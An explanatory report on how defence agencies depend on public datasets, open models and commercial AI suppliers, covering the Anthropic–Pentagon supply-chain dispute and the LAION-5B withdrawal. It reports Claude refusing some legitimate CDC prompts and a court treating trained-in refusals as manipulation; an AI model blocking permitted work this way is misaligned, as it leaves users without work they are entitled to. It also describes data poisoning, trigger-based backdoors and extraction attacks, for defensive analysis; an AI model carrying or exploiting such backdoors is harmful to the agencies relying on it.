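# Government and military dependence on AI built from shared public datasets and open models

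## What shared datasets and open models are, and why governments use them

Shared public datasets are collections of text, images or other data that anyone can download and use to train an AI model. Open models are trained models that somebody has put online for others to run or adapt. Defence and security agencies build AI tools from both. This saves them a great deal of work but makes them dependent on parts that they did not make and often cannot inspect. A fault in a widely used part can make many agencies' systems fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

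Governments discuss the problem as supply-chain risk, a term borrowed from manufacturing. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) gave an early definition of the AI supply chain as the data, tools, services, software and hardware that developers need to produce a model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) later published advice that singled out pretrained models and datasets from public websites. Agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), joined it in issuing a joint version in March 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*.

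### A vehicle detector, from public data to an analyst's desk

Suppose that a defence agency wants software that marks every vehicle in a satellite photograph, so that its analysts don't have to search each image by eye. Its engineers would build it from parts that already exist.

The engineers need a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. The program produces a guess about what a picture contains, and a training routine compares the guess with a label that a person attached to the picture, then adjusts the numbers to bring the next guess slightly closer. After many rounds, the model reproduces the patterns in its examples, including any mistakes in them.

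Few teams start this process from zero. Most download a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained on large general data. For pictures, that data has very often been ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) recounts that ImageNet appeared in 2009 with over 3 million labelled photographs, when the usual datasets held tens of thousands. By November 2024, other works had cited the original paper more than 76,000 times. Much computer vision work relies on a smaller extract of ImageNet, with about a million training images, from a 2012 competition. Engineers usually mean this extract when they speak of "a model trained on ImageNet", which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out is a source of confusion.

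A model trained to recognise everyday objects, such as dogs and teapots, is a useful start because edges and textures matter in satellite pictures too, but its training examples include few cars photographed from orbit. Engineers therefore fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller dataset specific to their task. An obvious choice is xView, which was made by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the satellite company DigitalGlobe and the Defense Innovation Unit (then DIUx), an office of the US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since late 2025. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, in images where one pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. Roughly 280,000 of those objects are vehicles, according to *cofga* (2021).

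The engineers would also need libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. They would use a general one such as PyTorch or TensorFlow together with a specialised one for finding objects. Ultralytics' specialised library already supports the xView dataset, as its documentation page *xView Dataset* shows. Libraries also depend on other libraries. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects that AI developers use in production. Those projects have 4,664 direct dependencies, and including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A vehicle detector would need only some of this code, but still more than any agency is going to read line by line.

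Engineers can download many of these parts from a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models and datasets from many makers. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary by Melina Beykou for RUSI, the British defence institute. Parts can change as people share them through such sites. Hugging Face's *xview subset classification* is a modified extract of xView in which someone cut the labelled objects out into separate image files. Its page credits the original makers but gives two versions of the licence, one of which omits the ban on commercial use. This is a small error in the dataset's provenance, the record of where a dataset or model came from and who changed it. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models and datasets from which it descends.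 If someone had recorded it, the detector's lineage would run from ImageNet through the pretrained model and xView to the finished tool.

Finally, a contractor packages the tool, the agency installs it, and an analyst sees boxes around cars. If the underlying model is open-weight, like Meta's Llama 3, anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The agency can therefore keep it on a closed network, which is very important for classified work. However, the training data usually does not come with the parameters, and the analyst cannot see any of these layers on the screen. According to the RUSI commentary, a buyer of an AI product has "limited or no insight into what sits beneath".

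A real tool similar to this imaginary one appeared in 2018. Maxar's *Discovering pattern of life activity using machine learning* describes a model that the satellite-imagery company trained on xView and used to pick out individual cars in Kabul over a period of time. Like the imaginary tool, the model was built from a public dataset and used for intelligence work. Maxar reports that the detections saved analysts valuable time, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

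### Why agencies reuse parts

Lam and colleagues note that most satellite imagery in the public domain has no labels, and several earlier research groups had collected and labelled their own. For xView, trained annotators at a single facility drew a box around each object by hand. Other annotators reviewed the boxes, and supervisors checked them again. Experts then labelled six sample squares from each batch and compared the results. A batch passed if the annotators had found 95 percent of the experts' objects and 75 percent of the annotators' boxes matched an expert's box. Two boxes matched if their overlap covered at least half of their combined area. An agency that declined to use public data would have to pay for something like this before it could train a model.

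Outsiders may also do better work. According to DIU's *xView Challenge Series*, the open competition built on xView drew more than 2,000 submissions, and the best algorithms beat the government's baseline by over 200 percent. The winner of a second competition, on assessing damage to buildings, was 266 percent more accurate than its baseline. Responders used the leading entries during the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020 and the California wildfires of 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency is among the listed users. These percentages come from the organiser and depend heavily on how weak the baselines were. The best detector that Lam and colleagues trained for their own paper scored only 0.26 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and its score for pickup trucks was below 0.01, which left plenty of room for improvement. Still, I doubt that weak baselines explain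 the whole gap, and the agencies that adopted the results presumably agree.

xView also complicates the picture of agencies as mere consumers of other people's work. Here the government made the dataset, gave it away and got better models back. The price was a wide circle of contributors whom it had not hired or vetted: a third competition, on detecting fishing vessels, had 1,900 registrants from 67 countries.

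Governments also use shared datasets and open models to save money and time. Fine-tuning lets a team skip the most expensive training, which somebody else has already paid for. In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) describes how Google engineers found in 2016 that a neural network would let them cut the code of Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500 while making the translations more accurate. So few lines were enough because they called on existing datasets, models and libraries, including TensorFlow, which alone contained 2.5 million lines.

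### The argument of "Poison in the Well"

Andrew Lohn wrote that brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, mainly as a warning. Developers use shared datasets, pretrained models and libraries but seldom check them. An attacker who corrupts one of these resources can therefore reach everyone who builds on it.

Attackers can target datasets through data poisoning, which means altering training data so that models trained on it behave as the attackers want. The crudest way is to change labels. Lohn imagines a data collector, paid by a foreign intelligence service, who relabels a fighter jet as a passenger jet. For the vehicle detector, the collector might delete the boxes around one type of truck. A reviewer could catch that. Subtler attacks leave every label correct. In one example, researchers made barely visible changes to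 pictures of frogs, and the resulting model mistook planes for frogs.

Attacks are easier to hide in pretrained models, since users often receive the parameters without the training data. The attacker can build in a backdoor (also called a trojan), a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Lohn describes a language model that classified reviews as positive or negative normally until the letters "cf" or "bb" appeared, which let the attacker control the result. For the vehicle detector, the trigger might be a painted mark on a roof. Backdoors can survive fine-tuning, according to research cited by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Ordinary testing is not much help either. It can detect poison that makes a model less accurate overall, but a backdoor affects only the inputs that the attacker has chosen.

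Machine-learning libraries contain accidental security flaws. TensorFlow's security page listed two vulnerabilities for 2019 and 34 for 2020. In 2019 researchers found a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity in NumPy, a numerical library that most major machine-learning frameworks rely on. Lohn also complains that libraries did a poor job of verifying the models and data they downloaded. The standard check is a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Machine-learning libraries generally didn't use hashes, and those that did often used MD5, a broken method that lets an attacker create a good file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint. Better hashes would fix that weakness. But as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, they would not reveal how a model's maker trained it, so a model can pass the check even if its maker put a backdoor in it.

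Lohn expected attacks because attackers had already targeted ordinary software. In April 2014 the public learnt of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption tool maintained by a handful of volunteers. A one-line command could extract private data from a vulnerable site, and at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. In the SolarWinds operation, revealed in December 2020, Russian hackers broke into many American companies and government agencies by hiding code in updates to a company's network-management software.

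Heartbleed and SolarWinds support different parts of Lohn's case. Heartbleed was an accident, so it shows how far one flaw can spread but not that anyone will plant one. SolarWinds does establish hostile intent, but the attackers broke into a single company's product, which is harder than contributing to a public project. Some of Lohn's lesser-known examples help fill the gap between the two. In 2016, an undergraduate got code onto 23 US government accounts and two military ones merely by giving packages names that resembled popular ones. The brief includes no real attack on a dataset or a pretrained model, only researchers' demonstrations. Lohn concedes that it is difficult to know exactly how serious the risks are.

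He made ten recommendations to the US government, five for understanding the risk and five for reducing it:

1. Keep funding research that looks for new attacks on shared resources.
2. Place staff who understand the machine-learning supply chain in the White House, the intelligence community and the Defense Department's acquisition offices.
3. Track who produces and distributes data, models and libraries, and include them in national supply-chain assessments.
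4. List the components that critical systems use most, which would be easier if projects kept inventories of their parts (bills of materials).
5. Create a repository of known-good versions, or at least a list of their hashes.
6. Hold competitions in detecting compromised resources, as the intelligence research agency IARPA already did with its TrojAI programme.
7. Set up AI red teams, groups that imitate attackers in order to test defences, at bodies such as the NSA and US Cyber Command.
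8. Pay for basic security repairs to libraries, datasets and models.
9. Start an international dialogue on which shared resources should be off-limits to attack, beginning with those for autonomous driving.
10. Maintain American dominance in making and distributing shared resources, and avoid driving rival nations off American platforms.

### Four meanings of "supply-chain risk"

Most of the brief concerns tampering, which means deliberately corrupting a part, for example with poisoned data, a backdoor or malicious code. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers published a corrupted release of LiteLLM, an open-source AI library, that stole cloud credentials and other secrets from its users. But people also use the phrase "supply-chain risk" for accidental defects, for loss of access and for control by a foreign or unwilling supplier, and a remedy for one of these may do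 nothing for the others.

Datasets can also have defects that nobody intended. Lam and colleagues admit that xView's annotators sometimes labelled a group of objects as one, and that a batch could pass their quality check even if a quarter of its boxes failed to match the experts'. The largest classes have hundreds of thousands of examples and the smallest have fewer than 1,000, according to *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). Reusing a dataset for a new purpose can create further problems. A model trained on xView would probably do badly at closer range, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). An agency that used the vehicle detector on footage from a low-flying drone might therefore miss vehicles even though nobody had done anything wrong. An analyst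 could not easily tell such a miss from sabotage, and checking the file's hash would not help, because the file is exactly the one its makers released.

Loss of access means that a part stops being available. Its maker may withdraw it, or a government may intervene, as when the US Treasury forced the code-sharing site GitHub to restrict access in sanctioned countries. China has since tried to build up domestic alternatives such as Gitee, which is why Lohn advised against cutting rivals off. The RUSI commentary points out that relying on a single supplier is risky even if that supplier is honest. In late 2025, for example, a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments disrupted carmakers' supplies of Nexperia chips. An agency can partly protect itself by keeping its own copies. The vehicle detector would keep working if xView vanished from the web, but the engineers would struggle to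 rebuild or audit it unless they had also saved the data.

Control by a foreign or unwilling supplier is a different risk, because the part remains available but the supplier decides what it does and who may use it. The risk is greatest when an agency uses a model over the internet and holds no copy, because the provider can then change the model without the agency's consent. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, with no earlier version for customers to go back to. The supplier of an open-weight model cannot alter or switch off a copy that the agency already holds, but it still chose the training data and may never have disclosed it. Lohn's tenth recommendation, to keep the main suppliers American, would reduce the risk from foreign suppliers but not the risk that an American supplier objects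 to what the military wants to do.

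## How the US Defense Department came to depend on commercial and open models

The Defense Department relied on outside code long before it bought language models. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Army smartphones, Navy warships and the Space Force's missile-warning satellites run on operating systems derived from Linux. AI-powered F-16s use Kubernetes, an open-source tool for running software across many machines. The brief estimates that over 96 percent of civil and military codebases contain open-source software. A codebase presumably counts even if it has only one open-source component, so the dependence is nearly universal but may often be slight.

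The department's use of open AI models is harder to count. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima to speed up its adoption of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). CSIS advised the department to collect data on where its systems used open models, which suggests that it had no such list.

Much more is known about its use of closed commercial models, because one supplier later took it to court. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, has supplied US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on classified government networks, which it reached through the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). The department's counterintelligence agency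 vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed:

- **March 2025:** The department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users.
- **June 2025:** The department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, approved Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified work.
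- **July 2025:** The department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic and GSA announced that all three branches of government could use Claude Gov.
- **Autumn 2025:** Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform.
- **9 January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum. It required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

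When Anthropic's relations with the Defense Department broke down at the end of February 2026, it was still the only AI company on the department's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Two sources told CBS that the military had used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began that weekend, though it is unclear how. OpenAI announced a deal with the department as Anthropic was losing its own, and the department's 2026 agreements for classified networks now cover several suppliers, including a developer of open-weight models.

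### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the department used the model, so it relied entirely on the contract.

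During the GenAI.mil talks, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

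The department's officials replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that internal policy already restricts autonomous weapons, so they saw no reason to repeat these limits in a contract. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, told CBS News that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. He objected that a commander would not want to do this in the middle of an operation. The department offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but Anthropic answered that the accompanying legal language would let the military disregard the limits.

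Even if the department had no plans for either use, accepting the two clauses would likely have reduced its control over how they were interpreted. The clauses would have given a private company a say in whether a given search counts as mass surveillance or a given drone counts as autonomous.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

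Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for the wider ban. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mondaq's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live*.

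### Whether anyone alleged tampering

The department's main justification for the "supply-chain risk" label, a four-page memo by Michael, raised the possibility of sabotage. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Most of this was contradicted or dropped during the litigation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model is static, so to update it Anthropic must train a new model and hand over a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government's lawyers then said that remote access was not their real concern and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned replacement.

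That is at least technically possible. Lohn feared this attack from makers of pretrained models, and a well-hidden backdoor could pass the department's tests. But any maker of a closed model could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. The difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic. Their evidence was its contract position, its public statements and an executive's question about one military operation, none of which is evidence of tampering.

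The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. One of the laws, which dates from 2010 and covers national-security systems, defines supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this definition covers covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and that the department had not properly considered milder measures.

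The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under this act. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The disagreement about the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's motives did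 not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions".

The incidents look minor in Lin's account. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in the military operation in a comment to a software vendor, but the company took no action, and Amodei told the department that it had no objection. Still, the first incident supports a narrow version of the majority's point, that a developer's training choices can interrupt a government user's work even when nobody intends harm.

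Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, which describe hostile or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. An article in the National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay. Such a provider could "deny" the government access, and might therefore qualify as a supply-chain risk.

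The two courts disagreed about the law and about retaliation, but neither found that Anthropic had sabotaged a model or hidden anything in one. Even Katsas wrote that the department excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The department therefore applied the label to a dispute over how the models could be used. Of the four kinds of supply-chain risk, this was control by an unwilling supplier, not tampering.

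The case is still open. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor. Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request. The administration opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

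### How hard it was to remove Claude

Several civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Replacing a language model can evidently be quick, at least when people use it mainly as a chat tool.

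The Defense Department gave itself more time. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors. Eight months after the designation, a spokesperson confirmed that the department had stopped using them, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Those eight months are a poor measure of how technically difficult the removal was, because the litigation may have slowed it and the work may have finished well before the announcement.

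Contractors had a harder time. Their trade associations told the California court that partnerships had been frozen, work had been disrupted, and members needed to re-engineer products to keep their contracts. The associations were supporting Anthropic's case and had reason to stress the damage, but law firms described similar confusion in advice to their own clients. According to Mondaq, different offices within a single agency sent contractors different forms for certifying that they did not use Claude. The forms differed in deadline and scope, and some prime contractors wrote their own versions for subcontractors. Contractors also had to work out whether the ban covered accounting tools that run on Claude or third-party programs with Claude embedded in them.

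The department knew exactly which part it wanted to remove, and the part came from a well-known company that was not hiding anything. Contractors still struggled to say where they were using it, which is probably the best evidence of hidden dependence in the affair. Finding every product that contains a particular open dataset would be much harder, because a dataset has no customer list or purchase records.

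The government's conduct also suggests that it found Claude difficult to give up. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy. Lin treated these facts as signs that the department did not truly fear sabotage, but they are equally good evidence that officials wanted the product. However, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the later agreements with other suppliers suggest that he was right.

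The appeals court gave weight to the same need when it declined in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

The Defense Department depended on Anthropic for permission to use Claude in new ways and for new versions as the technology improved. The copies of Claude it had already deployed would have kept running without the company's help.

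### The case for open-weight models

An open-weight model looks like an obvious remedy, because the department could download it and never have to negotiate with its maker again. CSIS made a version of this argument before the Anthropic dispute, when American legislators were considering limits on the release of such models. It claimed four main benefits for the department:

1. **More suppliers.** Training a large model is so expensive that a few companies may come to dominate the market. Open models give smaller firms something to build on.
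2. **Competition for maintenance.** Any qualified contractor can retune a model whose weights are available. With a closed model, only the developer can.
3. **Security and reliability.** The department can run the model on its own infrastructure, and outside researchers can look for faults in it.
4. **Specialised uses.** Contractors can adapt open models for military tasks that large commercial developers neglect.

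The maintenance argument for open models is the most persuasive, because the department has already learnt from hardware that if a manufacturer keeps an aircraft's technical data to itself, nobody else can service the aircraft. In a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion, the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bid did not fully meet requirements for an open design, and chose a company that would hand over the data. CSIS compares model weights to that technical data. A good open model could also give the department leverage when it negotiates with suppliers of closed models.

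The Anthropic case tests these claims. Open weights would have directly addressed the appeals court's main worry. If a model's training makes it refuse a legitimate task, a contractor with the weights can fine-tune it until it performs the task. The department would not have to ask the developer for an exception or wait for a new version.

Running an open model locally would have added less than CSIS suggests, because Claude, though closed, already ran on classified networks where Anthropic could neither see nor change it. The performance of a deployed copy of Claude Gov also could not drift over time, a problem CSIS warns of in closed models. Many of the security benefits of open weights seem to come from holding a fixed copy, which the department can obtain by contract.

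Open weights do not necessarily remove the developer's legal veto. A developer can attach terms of use to an open-weight licence, just as Anthropic attached them to Claude, and in both cases would have to rely on the law to enforce them. The department would be in a stronger position with an open model mainly because it could keep improving its copy during a dispute. But it would still need somebody to release the next generation, and CSIS acknowledges that many of the competitive open models have come from well-resourced companies. If those companies stop publishing models, the department will be left with an ageing one.

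Open models differ most from ordinary open-source software in how well they can be inspected. A programmer can find a flaw by reading source code, but nobody can read model weights that way. Access to the weights helps researchers diagnose failures and run deeper tests, but they may still miss a backdoor. CSIS counts a model as "open" if its weights are available, even if its training data is not. A model's country of origin still matters. CSIS's examples of open models include Qwen, which is Chinese, and the department has banned its staff from using DeepSeek, another Chinese open-weight family.

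CSIS calls its own evidence preliminary and asks for studies of cost and supply-chain security, which seems right. Its brief makes a good case that open weights would weaken a supplier's hold over the department, but offers much less on corrupted parts.

### The case for keeping commercial models out

The concern of Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) in *Mind the Gap* is closer to corrupted components. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They examine the use of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, in intelligence, surveillance and target selection. They conclude that the military may need to insulate its AI systems from commercial foundation models altogether, whether open or closed.

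The hardware and software used for AI resemble other hardware and software, which governments have long experience of checking. AI systems differ in what they have learnt from their training data. Commercial developers train their models on huge quantities of public and private data, including personal information scraped from the web or bought from brokers, and they cannot, or will not, remove all the personal information. A military that adapts such a model therefore inherits data it did not choose and cannot fully examine.

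Khlaaf and colleagues then describe three attacks that require only the ability to put questions to a model and observe its answers:

- In a **membership attack**, the attacker works out whether a particular item was in the training data.
- In **model inversion**, the attacker recovers some of the training data itself.
- In **model extraction**, the attacker trains a copy on the model's answers until the copy behaves like the original.

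These attacks work without access to the weights, so the three researchers think that keeping weights secret gives little protection. They also point out that military versions are often built on commercial models that anyone can use.

A foreign intelligence service ordinarily cannot query a model on a classified network, so it could not use these attacks directly to recover secret data from the military's copy. It could, however, practise on the public model that the military version is derived from and look for weaknesses that both share. Open weights would make this easier, because an attacker with the exact parameters can test millions of inputs in private, without a provider noticing the unusual traffic. The advice of CSIS and that of Khlaaf and colleagues conflict here, because publishing the weights frees the buyer from dependence on its supplier but also helps the attacker.

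Their evidence on harm is less direct. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems that they link to heavy civilian casualties in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model. The examples show that militaries will act on error-prone predictions made from personal data. It is reasonable to worry that a commercial language model might add to the danger, but the examples do not show that it would.

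Insulation would also be expensive. CSIS reports that leading companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on their most advanced models, and a military that wanted an equivalent built only from data it controlled would have to spend a similar amount. It would probably get a worse model, because these systems owe much of their ability to the variety of their training data. Khlaaf and colleagues answer that narrow models built for one military purpose perform better at it. That may well be true for finding vehicles in satellite photographs, but it is less convincing for summarising reports or writing code. Hegseth's praise for Claude suggests that the department valued a general-purpose model.

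Narrow models can have the same problem. The imaginary vehicle detector had a very narrow purpose, yet its engineers built it from public parts. An agency that banned foundation models but kept using public datasets and pretrained image models would still depend on parts made by strangers. To end that dependence, it would have to control the data at every stage. Khlaaf and colleagues also ask policymakers to pay more attention to provenance, which may be more practical than complete separation. An agency could require fully documented data for software that helps choose targets, and accept a commercial model for paperwork.

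France has taken a different approach, making an agreement with Mistral AI, a French company that CSIS lists among the developers of open models. A domestic supplier protects the French government from a foreign company's veto and a foreign government's export ban, but doesn't by itself protect it from corrupted training data. Web-scale datasets are available across borders, so a French model and an American one can easily be trained on the same corrupted page.

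## The withdrawal of LAION-5B and how one dataset's fault reaches many systems

LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion captioned images, had one of the best-documented faults of any shared dataset. Its makers withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher found that it contained links to child sexual abuse material. The fault was accidental, and the published accounts mention no military system that used the dataset. The case still matters to defence agencies because it is a rare full-scale test of whether anyone can recall a dataset that many developers have used.

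### How LAION built the dataset

LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a non-profit organisation that publishes datasets and tools for AI research. It wanted to give outsiders something comparable to the private collections on which companies such as OpenAI trained their image models. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The team started from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small American non-profit has been collecting since 2008. They searched the code of each page and took the address of every image that had alt text, the short description that appears when a picture does not load. They then downloaded the images using about 300 cheap cloud machines. They scored each image and its alt text with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption matches a picture, and discarded English pairs that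 scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90 percent of the original 50 billion images.

xView's annotators had looked at their satellite images one by one, but nobody did this for the remaining pairs. LAION used software to filter out illegal content. It kept most of the pornographic and offensive material, about 3 percent of the total by its pornography detector's count, but tagged it so that users could exclude it. It published only links to the pictures, so anyone training a model had to download them from their original sites. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it for deployed systems without careful investigation.

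Developers used LAION-5B widely. Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, was trained on several subsets of it. Researchers used the dataset or its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, to reproduce CLIP, to build models that answer questions about pictures, and to study faces and invasive species. Google trained the first version of its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, but told 404 Media that it never released that version and used no LAION data in later ones (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023).

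### What the Stanford Internet Observatory found

The first warning came in August 2022, long before the withdrawal, when somebody reported a LAION-5B entry to the model hub Hugging Face because its caption related to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway, according to 404 Media. A tip from another AI researcher eventually reached David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, who began investigating around September 2023 and published his report on 20 December.

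Thiel could not simply look at the pictures, because American law forbids most researchers to view or search for such material. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, therefore relied on fingerprints and on outside organisations with legal permission to check the results. He described the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

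1. He took the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which unlike ordinary ones still match after small changes to an image, and compares them with those of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined the matches and discarded false alarms.
3. He searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
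4. For images that might not be in any database, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
5. He compared the ordinary hashes in LAION's records with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Thiel checked more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected CSAM images. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

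The true total is uncertain. About 30 percent of the links Thiel tried were dead, so developers who had downloaded the pictures earlier probably received some that he could not check. His "gut feeling" was that the total might be two to five times what he had found. LAION later compared the whole dataset with Thiel's hashes and 16.2 million from child-protection organisations, and found 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. LAION (2024) calls this an upper limit in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* and says it refutes higher estimates. But the limit applies only to material that had already been catalogued, while Thiel's guess also included uncatalogued images.

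By LAION's count, about one entry in 2.6 million was a bad link. It is unclear how much so few images affected the models. The Stanford paper, as quoted by 404 Media, says the images probably had some influence, especially where the same one appeared repeatedly, but not necessarily a drastic one. An image generator can also produce abusive pictures by combining what it has learnt from legal pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. The case is therefore much better evidence about how to detect and recall bad data than about how such data affects a model.

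### What LAION could and could not recall

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day it learnt from the press that the report was about to come out. It urged everyone who held a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links, but nobody could make them do so. The Stanford Internet Observatory points out in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or to stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts the data.

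Publishing a corrected version was also difficult because anyone with the old list could compare it with the new one and use the missing entries to find the abuse images. LAION therefore removed far more entries than it needed to. Re-LAION-5B, released in August 2024, came in one version with about 65 million fewer entries and a stricter one with about 176 million fewer, so the few thousand suspect links were hidden among millions of harmless ones. Holders of old copies could safely delete whatever was missing from the new list. LAION could do the matching without visiting any links because it had computed a hash for every image in early 2023, as a precaution after researchers showed how an attacker might poison such datasets.

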